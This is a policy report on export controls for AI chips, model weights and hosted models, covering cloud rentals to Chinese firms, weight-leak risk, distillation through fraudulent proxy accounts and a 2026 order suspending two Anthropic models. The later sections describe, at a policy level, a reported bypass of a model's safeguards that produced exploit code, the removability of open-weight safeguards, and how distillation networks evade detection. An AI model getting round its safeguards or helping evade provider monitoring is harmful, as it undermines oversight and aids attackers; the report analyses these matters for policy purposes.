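The duty continues after the sale. If a data centre begins with Japanese customers and later rents more than the threshold to Chinese ones, the change counts as an in-country transfer and needs a licence. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that chips already installed abroad can come under the control this way. WilmerHale adds that an operator is responsible even if another company imported the chips, and that foreign data centres run by American companies are not exempt. Anyone who ships chips without a licence must tell the recipient about these duties and keep a record of doing so.

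#### Existing contracts and the exemption

Data centres that were already providing significant computing power to covered companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", according to Morrison Foerster's quotation from the rule. WilmerHale objects that BIS has not said exactly which prohibition such a data centre would violate and has not defined "significant" for this purpose. The deadline could also conflict with long contracts. Tan says that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's capacity for five to seven years.

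BIS reviews applications case by case. It exempts data centres that provide the computing power only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content on services such as video apps and online shops. The system must do nothing else and cannot include a model that generates text, images or software. According to Legal 500, anyone who uses the exemption must report the Chinese company's name, the amount of computing power and the checks they made.

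Recommender systems are an important use of AI chips for a company like ByteDance, so the exemption could be large. Compliance is also hard to verify, because the same chips can switch between ranking videos and training a language model, and Tan notes that cloud companies generally say they do not monitor what customers run.

A small data centre that rents all of its 600 H100s to one Chinese company is below the new threshold of 12 million TPP, but under BIS's reading of the 2023 control it still needed a licence for the chips, because the company uses more than half of the capacity.

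### One customer and three providers

Suppose a Chinese company uses 1,500 H100s, which have a combined TPP of 23.7 million, about twice the threshold. It gets them through three contracts:

| Provider | Who signs the contract | H100s | TPP | What the provider must discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The company itself | 600 | 9.5 million | Where its headquarters are |
| B | A subsidiary in Europe | 500 | 7.9 million | Who the ultimate parent is |
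| C | An independent contractor | 400 | 6.3 million | For whom the contractor is training a model |

An inspector could identify only the first customer as Chinese from the contracts. B has to trace its customer's ownership, perhaps through several holding companies. Ownership records would not help C, because the contractor is independent. C has to ask what the work is for, and may have to rely on the contractor's answer.

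If A and B operate their sites as one system, the 1,100 H100s they provide count together and exceed the threshold. Provider A could also exceed the threshold alone by renting another 200 H100s to a second Chinese company. This would bring the total at its data centre to 800, although neither customer would use enough to require a licence.

If the three providers are unconnected, each sees only its own part of the company's computing use. Splitting a training run among distant sites is possible but harder, because the sites have to keep exchanging results. The company could also use the three clusters for separate projects. In either case, somebody has to compare the providers' records to find the company's total use.

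The supplier may be best placed to do this. If the same server builder sold to all three, it should have information about each provider's customer checks, and the same parent company might appear in two of the files. BIS can demand those files, but the rule does not seem to create a central register where an official would notice the match. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) lists the questions a provider must now ask, such as who ultimately benefits from the computing, none of which can be answered from a shipping document.

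### How renting differs from smuggling

Officers can stop a shipment of smuggled chips, but a company that rents chips in a foreign data centre has nothing shipped to it. An inspector who visits the data centre will find every server in place, with genuine chips inside, but won't learn who is using them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls cloud access "a path of least resistance" for companies that want to get round controls on physical chips.

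Changing providers is also easier than changing smuggling routes. The customer needs a new contract with a provider that has free capacity, but no new brokers, freight firm or front company to receive goods. A restriction in one country could therefore quickly push rentals to other countries, which is a good reason for the new control to apply worldwide.

Renting leaves a trail of contracts, invoices, payments and login records. The operator can also cut off a customer's access, which nobody outside China can do with a smuggled server in Shenzhen. Cutting off access does not retrieve a model the customer has already downloaded, so it is most useful during a long training run.

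The operator is also easier to deter than a smuggler. It has valuable equipment at a known address, and it will want to buy the next generation of chips. BIS can threaten to cut off that supply without arresting anyone or collecting a fine.

### Know-your-customer checks for cloud companies

A cloud company's know-your-customer check has to establish who is renting, who owns or controls the renter, and what the renter will do with the chips. BIS had begun to require such checks before November. When it eased its review of H200 sales to China in January 2026, it required buyers to screen for unauthorised remote users. The Federal Register text also requires applicants to list remote users located in, or with parent companies in, eight places including China, Russia and Iran, so BIS sees the names before it approves a sale. Under the November control, BIS sees them only if somebody applies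 for a licence, reports a recommender system or has to produce its records.

Tan suggests strict checks for companies on the Entity List and their affiliates, and an audit of any renter that exceeds a certain amount of computing power. BIS would examine licence applications only for clusters large enough to train frontier models. This would spare most customers, though it would miss a military laboratory that needs only a few chips. Tan also acknowledges that shell companies can hide owners, that customers can disguise their location online and that a company can spread its work over several clusters.

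The Cloud Security Act, which two members of Congress introduced on 26 June 2026, would require less of providers. It would let them voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). One of its sponsors says that providers need "legal clarity" before they report customers. The bill could help providers that already want to report misuse, but it would give them no reason to investigate paying customers.

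#### Privacy and cost

Cloud companies say they avoid monitoring customers' work partly to protect privacy, but many useful checks do not require such monitoring. A provider can count the chips a customer uses, and compare the customer's declared owner with the company that pays the bills, without opening the customer's files. Checking what the chips are doing is more intrusive, but the recommender exemption and the rule on training for other companies both depend on it. An honest hospital or bank might reasonably refuse to let a provider inspect its data to prove that a different customer is not Chinese.

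The checks also cost money. Tan expects providers to do most of the work, because BIS already struggles to enforce the hardware controls. Tan also warns that some data centres might switch to Chinese chips to avoid the checks, though that seems unlikely to happen soon, since Tan says Chinese suppliers have very few AI chips to export. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* adds that limits on remote access would probably slow AI development in the United States as well.

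Foreign governments may object to American officials deciding which customers data centres in their countries can serve, and China can retaliate. After the United States extended the Entity List to majority-owned subsidiaries in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, which American weapons makers need for magnets. Both governments then suspended their measures.

### The Remote Access Security Act

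The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit authority over remote access to controlled chips. An earlier version passed the House of Representatives in 2024 and stalled in the Senate. The House passed the current version on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. Four senators, two from each party, back the Senate version, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The Senate had not passed it by mid-November. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce the bill.

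The bill would let BIS write rules that treat remote access like an export and punish companies that break them, but it would not itself ban any rental. BIS has now written such a rule without the bill. The bill would still resolve WilmerHale's doubt about whether current law allows everything in the November rule, and it would let BIS regulate rentals inside the United States.

National Law Review finds that the November rule does not cover American data centres, because chips installed there have never been exported. Tan argues that Congress should close the foreign and American routes together, since Chinese customers who can no longer rent in Malaysia might turn to a data centre in Texas. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* supports the bill but argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

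### Whether renting is better because it stays visible

Some people would rather have Chinese companies rent chips than smuggle them, because the United States can gather intelligence from rentals. Tan explains that American law lets intelligence agencies collect information from US cloud providers about foreigners abroad, which might reveal what Chinese developers are building. Washington could also threaten to cut off rentals in a crisis, but it can use that threat only once, and a ban would give Beijing another reason to develop its own chips.

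The argument about visibility works best for American cloud companies, but many of the known rentals are with other firms. Tan thinks Chinese customers probably prefer data centres outside the United States because Washington has more power to collect intelligence at home. An independent operator in Malaysia keeps invoices, but the US government may not read them. King knows of no provider that shares how much it rents to Chinese companies, and the wide range of 670,000 to 9 million suggests that visibility is poor.

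A rental business can also hide smuggling. A cloud company has a believable reason to order thousands of servers, and if some of them disappear, its genuine customers make the rest of the business look normal. The allegation against Megaspeed is unproven.

Restricting rentals will probably send some customers to smugglers, but it is unlikely to send all of them, at least not quickly. Even King's lower figure equals about 17 months of smuggling at the rate Epoch AI estimates for 2025, and a single order of 36,000 chips would be hard to hide. A company that needs 2,000 chips is more likely to find a smuggler than one that needs a cluster the size of ByteDance's.

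The November rule could also make some rentals more visible, because an operator that applies for a licence has to tell BIS about its Chinese customers, but operators have less reason to apply if they expect a refusal. BIS could approve some rentals if the operator reports how many chips each customer uses. This would give the US government much of the information that supporters of renting assume it already has.

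## Theft, leaks and open release of model weights

A Chinese laboratory that trains a model on rented chips in Malaysia can bring the model's weights home as a file. If somebody steals that file, the laboratory still has its copy, and the thief can make more for almost nothing. Economists call such a good non-rival. Chips are rival goods, and much of the economics of smuggling depends on this, since a buyer cannot get a chip that customs officers have seized.

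### One leak can supply everyone

Seizing a quarter of 100 smuggled chips leaves buyers with 75. A weight file can be copied, so if officers stop 99 of 100 people trying to pass it on, the remaining person can still supply every customer. Security therefore has to keep the first copy from getting out.

Suppose that 50 organisations hold the weights of a model, including the developer, its cloud providers and customers who run it on their own machines. Each has a 1% chance of leaking the file in a given year, a figure invented for illustration. If the risks are independent:

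Chance of at least one leak = 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

After a public leak, supply has no fixed limit. The table applies the same formula to other cases.

| Holders | Yearly chance of a leak at each | At least one leak in a year | At least one leak in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1% | 39% | 92% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 22% | 71% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 5% | 22% |
| 5 | 1% | 5% | 22% |

Cutting the number of holders of model weights from 50 to five reduces the risk of a leak as much as making each of the 50 ten times safer, and is probably easier.

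The formula assumes that leaks at different holders are independent, which is rarely true. If all 50 keep the file with the same cloud company, and only a failure there could expose it, they all leak together and the yearly chance of a leak is 1%. If a single thief tries one holder after another and stops at the first success, two leaks never happen in the same year and the chance could be as high as 50%. A flaw in software that all the holders use would put the chance between those two figures. For example, if the risk at each holder is 0.5% in nine years out of ten and 5.5% in the tenth, the average is still 1%, but the chance of at least one leak in a given year is about 29%.

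Holders also differ in how secure they are, and a thief can look for the weakest. If one of the 50 has a 20% chance of a leak and the others 0.6% each, the chance of at least one leak is about 40%. Reducing the weakest holder's chance to 0.6% lowers that total to 26%.

The one-leak argument is strongest when someone posts the weights publicly. A government that steals a model has little reason to share it, so the theft may add only one user. But the weights could then leak from that government too.

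### What a thief needs besides the file

Running a large model takes a lot of memory. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the learned numbers in the weight file. If each takes one byte, the file is 2,800 gigabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one running copy needs at least 35 of them, or about half as many if the operator compresses the numbers further. If the servers in the Lui indictment have eight chips each, five would hold the 35 chips and would cost about $1.4 million at the indictment's price.

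A well-funded criminal group could afford that, let alone a government. One copy can answer several users at once. But a thief who wants to run 1,000 copies needs 35,000 H100s, about as much computing power as Tencent reportedly rented in Japan. A thief also needs engineers who can make dozens of chips work as one system, usually without the developer's help.

Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a state like Russia couldn't make money by selling public access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips and the economies of scale to match OpenAI's prices. The possible exception is a model that nobody else sells. A thief may still want the weights for espionage or military work, where profit doesn't matter.

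Theft also lets a laboratory skip training, which needs far more chips than running a copy of the model. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 29,000 H100s for 100 days, if each sustained 400 trillion operations a second. If a laboratory can steal the weights, a control that denied it those chips has achieved much less. Chip controls and weight security therefore support each other, because good security makes it harder to skip training and a shortage of chips limits how much a thief can do with stolen weights.

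Stolen model weights become outdated because the thief does not get later versions. A year-old copy may be nearly worthless to a company trying to compete with the developer, but it can be just as useful as before to someone who wants to break into hospital computer systems, except where defenders have fixed the weaknesses it exploits.

A given capability also becomes cheaper to run. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a Stanford estimate that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold in under two years. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models a related trend, in which the cost of reproducing a capability falls once a leading developer has demonstrated it. More actors then find the capability worth acquiring, including some that a government wants to exclude. Security that prevents theft for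 two years may therefore delay many actors by only two years, because after that they can get the capability without stealing it.

### Known leaks

The best-known leak of weights followed Meta's release of its LLaMA models to approved researchers in February 2023. About a week later, somebody posted the files online. Meta asked websites to remove them, but copies were already circulating. The largest version had 65 billion parameters, less than a fortieth of Kimi K3's total. Hobbyists soon got the smallest version running on laptops. In July, Meta itself published the weights of the next generation.

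In January 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a model. Mistral had much less control over a customer's staff than over its own.

There seems to be no publicly confirmed theft of a leading closed model's weights, but this is only weak evidence that none has happened. Copying weights, unlike stealing chips, leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice. A developer that does find out may prefer not to announce the theft.

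Anthropic had two lapses of other kinds in 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* that the company had left internal documents in an unsecured data store. The details she describes concern an upcoming model and a private event, not model weights.

In April, Fortune (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that a group had been using Claude Mythos Preview without permission since its release. Anthropic said it was investigating a claim of unauthorised access through a supplier. Anthropic had limited the model to about 40 companies, but David Lindner, a security executive at another firm, told Fortune that thousands of people at those companies probably had access, which he said made a leak nearly inevitable.

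The group reportedly had access to the model, but there is no suggestion that it had the weights. Anthropic could therefore revoke its access, whereas nobody could do that to people who had downloaded the LLaMA weights. The case still shows that counting companies can understate how many people have access, because 40 companies may mean several thousand employees and an unknown number of suppliers.

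### RAND's security levels

In 2024, RAND, an American research organisation, proposed five security levels (SL) for rating how well a developer protects its weights. Each level corresponds to the kind of attacker that the protection should usually stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for opportunities | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
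| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by those agencies | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

RAND judged that no developer could yet reach SL5, and urged companies to start investing immediately in case AI improved quickly.

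A single estimate of the risk of theft, such as 1%, can mislead because the risk depends on both the security level and the attacker. An organisation at SL2 might have a 1% chance of losing its weights in a year when only amateurs are interested, but a very high chance if a foreign intelligence service makes the theft a priority. SL4 protection at the developer's headquarters also does not help much if a partner keeps another copy at SL2.

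Raising the security level also hinders research, because fewer people can work directly with the model. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) treats patching known flaws as a fairly manageable technical problem, but considers it much harder to guard against insiders and to balance security with productivity. A company racing competitors has a reason to choose less security than a government would like, because it bears only part of the harm from a theft.

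### The American control on closed weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. BIS created a new category for these weights, Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091.

Holland & Knight report that the November 2026 rule removed ECCN 4E091 and a provision that had extended it to some weights produced abroad. BIS had never enforced the 2025 framework, as it acknowledged in a passage quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. There is therefore no evidence about how well a licence requirement for weights works.

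The control could have reduced theft only indirectly, because a thief would not have applied for a licence. Developers would have needed permission to place closed weights in many foreign data centres, which would have limited the number of holders. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*, the framework also imposed security conditions on the storage of advanced models in riskier countries. In the example of the 50 holders, both measures would lower the chance of theft, the first by reducing the number of holders and the second by reducing the risk at each.

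Akin Gump also note that freely available weights were exempt. A developer might therefore have needed a licence to send its model to one data centre in Vietnam, but not to publish it worldwide. The exemption had some logic, because a licence for one destination is pointless once everybody can download the file. But it meant that the control relied on developers wanting to keep their best models private, as most American companies do for commercial reasons.

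Since the rule was removed, the United States has had no general licence requirement aimed at closed weights. The Commerce Department can still act against a single company, as the June 2026 order to Anthropic showed.

### Open-weight models as a lawful substitute

Users can lawfully switch from a closed model to an open-weight one, so leakage through this channel depends mainly on how good a substitute the open-weight model is.

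Meta popularised open weights with Llama, and in early 2025 DeepSeek's R1 model drew attention to China's open releases. OpenAI and Google also publish some models but keep their most capable ones closed, according to Scientific American. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes widespread adoption of Chinese open models around the world.

People often say that open models trail closed ones by a few months, but the gap depends heavily on the task. Kimi K3 is a useful example because British and American government institutes published a joint assessment of its hacking ability on 23 July 2026, a few days before Moonshot was due to release the weights. Woodward and Rogoyski summarise the results:

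| Test | Kimi K3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Score on 41 recent flaws in a browser component | 32% | 24% for the previous best open model |
| Full control of the program, out of the same 41 | 0 | 20 on average for the best closed models |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 for the leading American models |
| Completed attacks on that network, out of ten | 1 | 6 or 7 for the best closed models |

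The open model was well behind on the hardest outcome, but it did complete the network attack once, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. If its true success rate is one in ten and attempts are independent, someone who tries ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. On a real network, though, earlier failures might alert the defenders. The one-in-ten rate is also uncertain because it comes from only ten attempts, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

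The assessors switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure the models' maximum capabilities. Ordinary customers can't do this. Kimi K3's safeguards, however, did not stop it from attempting attacks, and anyone with the weights can try to remove those safeguards. The scores therefore overstate the practical gap between the models for a criminal without special access.

Open models may already be good enough for other tasks. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM 5.3, another Chinese model, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. An attacker can use a published fix to locate the flaw, so this task is easier than the hardest one in the Kimi K3 assessment.

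Open release also gets round the hardware limit more easily than theft does. Companies with large data centres can host Kimi K3 and sell access to it. One observer told Scientific American that publishing the weights would "unlock all that extra compute capacity" that other companies had built. A thief would struggle to get a well-known cloud company to run a stolen model, so publishing a model may spread its abilities much further than theft would.

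### The encryption controls of the 1990s

The United States has tried to restrict software exports before. In the early 1990s it classed strong encryption software as a munition, so companies needed a licence to sell it abroad. Officials wanted intelligence agencies to be able to read foreign communications.

In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon reached other countries. Federal investigators spent about three years considering charges against him and dropped the case in 1996. Supporters also printed the program's source code as a book, which people abroad could buy and scan. Foreign companies wrote their own strong encryption products.

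American companies often sold foreigners weaker encryption with 40-bit keys. Trying every possible key takes at most 2⁴⁰ attempts, or about 1.1 trillion, and in 1995 a researcher in France used idle computers to decrypt a message protected by a 40-bit key in about eight days. The versions sold inside the United States had 128-bit keys, which nobody could have broken by trying every key. The government abandoned most of the export restrictions in January 2000.

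Foreigners who cared about secrecy could get PGP or a foreign product, so strong encryption may have reached nearly all the people whom intelligence agencies most wanted to watch. The control probably affected the harmless majority more than its targets, because ordinary customers used the weak encryption that came with their browser.

A licence requirement for small AI models would probably work no better than the one for PGP, because the models run on ordinary computers, anyone can pass them on, and developers in several countries make them.

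The comparison with PGP fails for a model the size of Kimi K3. Controlling hardware would have done nothing to stop PGP, which ran on any personal computer, but a copy of Kimi K3 is of little use without dozens of advanced chips. A few good programmers could write a substitute for PGP, while training a substitute for a leading model takes thousands of chips and a lot of money. A good encryption program also stays useful for many years, so controls on it were pointless after the first leak. A leaked model may be well behind the best ones within a year, so keeping weights secret for that long can be worthwhile even if they leak later.

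### Does restriction drive users to ungoverned models?

Gomes argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative may move risks elsewhere if users turn to informal tools, foreign cloud companies, or providers outside Western regulation. A hosted model leaves records with its provider, but a downloaded one can run unobserved on a private computer.

His evidence is suggestive at best. In a Gartner survey he cites, 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. This shows that people ignore their employers' rules when a tool is useful. It is weak evidence about government controls, and the tools were mostly hosted services whose providers can still see what customers do.

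Gomes also points out that closed models are vulnerable if the provider lets customers retrain them, because a small amount of retraining can weaken the safeguards. But the provider can inspect the training data or close the customer's account. NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, explains that developers who publish weights cannot withdraw access or moderate use, and that people who have downloaded a file can share it even after websites remove it.

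Hendrycks and colleagues begin their case for restriction with the threat from terrorists and small hostile states. They want governments to know where advanced chips are, developers to protect the weights of the strongest models, and AI companies to block malicious use. They compare this to how states limit the spread of uranium to control nuclear weapons. Weights are much harder to control than uranium, which is one reason to control chips as well, as they propose.

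The importance of displacement depends on who switches. If a hospital switches from a closed American model to an open Chinese one, officials lose some oversight, but the hospital is not a threat. A criminal who wants no supervision probably prefers an open model already, so restricting closed models does not displace him. Restriction does the most good when it denies him abilities that no open model has, such as those Kimi K3 lacked in the browser test, and little good when anyone can download a model with the same abilities.

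American policy has so far put more effort into closed models. President Trump signed an order in June 2026 requiring a framework for testing advanced models before release, but Tech Brew reported in August that the voluntary reviews would leave out open-weight models. One possible reason it gave is that users can remove any safeguards the review approved. That is a better argument for testing what the model can do than for skipping the test, because the developer can't recall the weights after release. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told AI companies they were considering adding open-weight models to the framework.

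Including American open models would still leave out Kimi K3. Some Americans want to compete with the Chinese releases instead. Microsoft (2026) called in an open letter for a strong American ecosystem of open models, which would let more people use AI on their own infrastructure. *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (Daniels and Dohmen, 2026) also recommends more support for open models, together with changes to export controls, to counter China's influence. A good American alternative might well persuade a hospital or a ministry to switch back from a Chinese model. But criminals could still download Kimi K3, and if the American model were better, they would have a more capable model to download.

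## Resold access to hosted models and copying by distillation

A company in Beijing can send prompts to a hosted American model and receive answers without any chip or weight file crossing a border. The main obstacle is the developer's decision about who may have an account.

### Regional bans and resold accounts

Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) cites national security as the reason. Like the American chip controls since 2023, the ban depends on where a customer's parent company is based as well as where the customer is. Because the ban is a condition of sale rather than a law, a Chinese company that uses Claude through a false account breaks Anthropic's terms of service and perhaps the law on fraud. It has not clearly broken export law, because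 BIS had long advised that using software over a network is not an export.

Customers that Anthropic refuses to serve can buy access through resellers. According to Anthropic, commercial proxy services open large numbers of fraudulent accounts and use them to sell access to Claude and other leading models. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed requests from AI laboratories with those of unrelated customers, which made the laboratories harder to identify.

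Closing an account does little damage to a business like this. Suppose a network of 20,000 accounts has to replace 4,000 of them every month. At an illustrative price of $5 per new account, the monthly bill is $20,000. If stricter identity checks raise the price to $100, the bill is $400,000, and the reseller has to charge its customers more. Anthropic says it has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters exploited most. Honest students and small companies have to go through the same checks.

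Resold access ends when the account behind it closes, but a customer who has used the hosted model's answers to train another model can keep using that model.

### How distillation works

In distillation, a laboratory writes a large set of prompts covering the abilities it wants, sends them to a stronger model (the teacher) and saves the answers. It then trains its own model (the student) to give the same answers. At each word, the student assigns a probability p to the word the teacher used, and training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the error, −ln p. For example, raising p from 10% to 50% reduces the error from 2.3 to 0.7. After many millions of such corrections, the student writes much like the teacher and can often solve the same kinds of problem.

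The teacher model can also generate tasks for the student model to practise on, or grade the student's attempts. The student then learns by trial and error, so the teacher's own answers limit it less.

Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it also published smaller models that it had trained on about 800,000 of R1's answers. This training made the smaller models much better at mathematics.

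Abilities that show in the answers, such as working through a proof or checking code before returning it, probably transfer best. Factual knowledge transfers only if the prompts draw it out, and a student model can copy the teacher's confident tone without acquiring its knowledge. A small student may also lack the capacity to learn everything in the answers. Anthropic warns that the teacher's safeguards are unlikely to survive. This is plausible because a laboratory collecting useful answers has little reason to train on refusals.

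The answers can be very cheap. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges in the campaigns it detected. If each answer averaged 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that developers charge for) and cost $15 per million tokens, the total would be about $500,000, less than the price of two of the H100 servers in the Lui indictment. The answer length and token price are assumptions, and long programming tasks could cost ten times as much, but even $5 million is little compared with the cost of developing a leading model.

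Anthropic can close the accounts, but the laboratory keeps the answers and the model it trained on them. If the laboratory publishes that model's weights, people who never had an account can use the model too. The laboratory needs chips to run the model, as it would with stolen weights, but distillation also requires chips for training.

### The accusations against three Chinese laboratories

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

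| Laboratory | Exchanges | What Anthropic says it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Multi-step tasks, tool use, coding, data analysis and computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Multi-step coding and tool use |

MiniMax accounts for nearly 80% of the exchanges and DeepSeek for about 1%. Anthropic says it detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. If so, MiniMax wanted the improvement immediately, and a developer that releases better models also gives distillers better outputs to train on.

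Anthropic says it attributed all three campaigns with high confidence, using technical records and in some cases reports from other companies. It says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched data from the Moonshot accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. It has not published the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check the attribution. OpenAI has also accused DeepSeek of distilling its models.

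The number of exchanges is weak evidence of how much the laboratories gained. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges equal less than a fifth of the answers it used to train the small R1 models, but they could still be valuable if they were unusually good. Some of the prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. Such explanations are useful training material, although they may not match how Claude reached the answer. Anthropic could also count only the exchanges it detected on its own models.

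Anthropic also says that the rapid progress of these laboratories depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models, and that people wrongly treat this progress as evidence that export controls don't work. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that the same progress shows the controls failed to open a lasting gap and pushed China to build its own cheaper, open models.

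Both could be partly right. To find out how far each is right, somebody would have to train the same model with and without Claude's answers and compare the results. Anthropic cannot do this for MiniMax, and it has a commercial interest in the outcome because it competes with these laboratories and supports the chip controls.

### What the provider can see

A provider can analyse every request, whereas customs officers open only a small share of packages and may never see a missed one again. The provider can also keep a record of requests and return to it when another account starts behaving in the same way. Anthropic, for example, required customers of Fable 5, a model released in June 2026, to let it keep their data for 30 days, partly so that it could investigate misuse.

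The provider knows much less about who is asking. A reseller's account hides the user much as a shell company hides the buyer of a server, and a single distillation prompt can look like an ordinary request for help with data analysis. Anthropic looks for tens of thousands of similar prompts across hundreds of accounts that all target the same narrow ability.

Judging accounts one at a time would wrongly flag many honest customers. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, 24,000 of them fraudulent, and its detector catches 90% of the fraudulent accounts but also flags 0.5% of the honest ones. It would correctly flag 21,600 accounts and wrongly flag almost 50,000, so about seven in ten flagged accounts would belong to honest customers. Looking for groups of accounts that act together should work better, because thousands of unrelated customers rarely ask for the same thing in the same way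 at the same time. This method is less useful against a careful user with one account.

The R Street Institute, an American think tank, argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, since inspectors track goods by serial number. This is a good objection to controls on files that anyone can copy, but a hosted model has a chokepoint in the developer's servers. In June 2026 Anthropic cut off access through its servers within hours, though it could not block some people while still serving others.

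### The June 2026 order

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was only for a small group of trusted partners who use it to defend computer systems.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign person, including the company's own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

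#### The disputed reason for it

Researchers at Amazon found a way round Fable 5's safeguards that made the model identify software flaws and, in one case, write exploit code. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the method could produce a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) instead describes a narrow technique that found a few minor, already known flaws.

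Anthropic later tested eight less capable models and said they could all produce the same exploit. One was Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, which the US government could not have switched off. If these tests are right, the order denied very little to a foreign attacker who used the reported technique. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and they don't rule out a more serious bypass that nobody had yet found.

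#### The legal basis

The department relied on its power to control emerging technologies and on a rule that lets BIS tell a company that particular exports need a licence because they might reach foreign military intelligence. As Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains, that rule concerns specific countries, including China and Russia, and nobody had used it to restrict every foreigner. The department had also never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

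The Harvard Law Review adds that the order may have covered answers the models had not yet written, although BIS has said that potential access to technology does not count as releasing it. One customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers. The government withdrew the order after 18 days.

#### Exemptions and withdrawal

On 26 June a second letter exempted a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Tech Policy Press. The exemption applied only to Mythos 5, so the model with fewer safeguards returned first, for a set of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. This was probably because the government and Anthropic knew who these users were. They had no such list for Fable 5. On the same day another developer released a new model only to a small group whose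 names it had given to the government, so it never had to withdraw the model from the public.

The department withdrew all the controls on 30 June. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, cited a new BIS evaluation of the "diversion risks" (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July with an additional filter that, according to Anthropic, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also stops a larger number of harmless requests during ordinary programming and passes them to an older model.

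#### What the order cost

The order affected many people who had nothing to do with the risk. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the order barred computer-security teams in partner countries. Woodward and Rogoyski add that businesses and governments in allied countries lost the models without warning and had no contractual remedy. Rozenshtein thought a ban on foreign staff could exclude some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the fault.

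Graylin and Rosenwasser probably exaggerate when they say that a ban on foreign nationals locks most engineers at American laboratories out of their own models. Their reason is that up to 70% of technical staff are foreign-born, but many foreign-born engineers have become citizens or permanent residents, and Rozenshtein explains that export law does not treat either group as foreign.

In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. Checking nationality would have let Anthropic keep Fable 5 running for Americans, but nationality is a poor indicator of which users are dangerous. A check would block a Canadian nurse but admit an American who works for a reseller. It would also be least effective against skilled evaders, such as the networks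 Anthropic describes, which already open accounts under false pretences.

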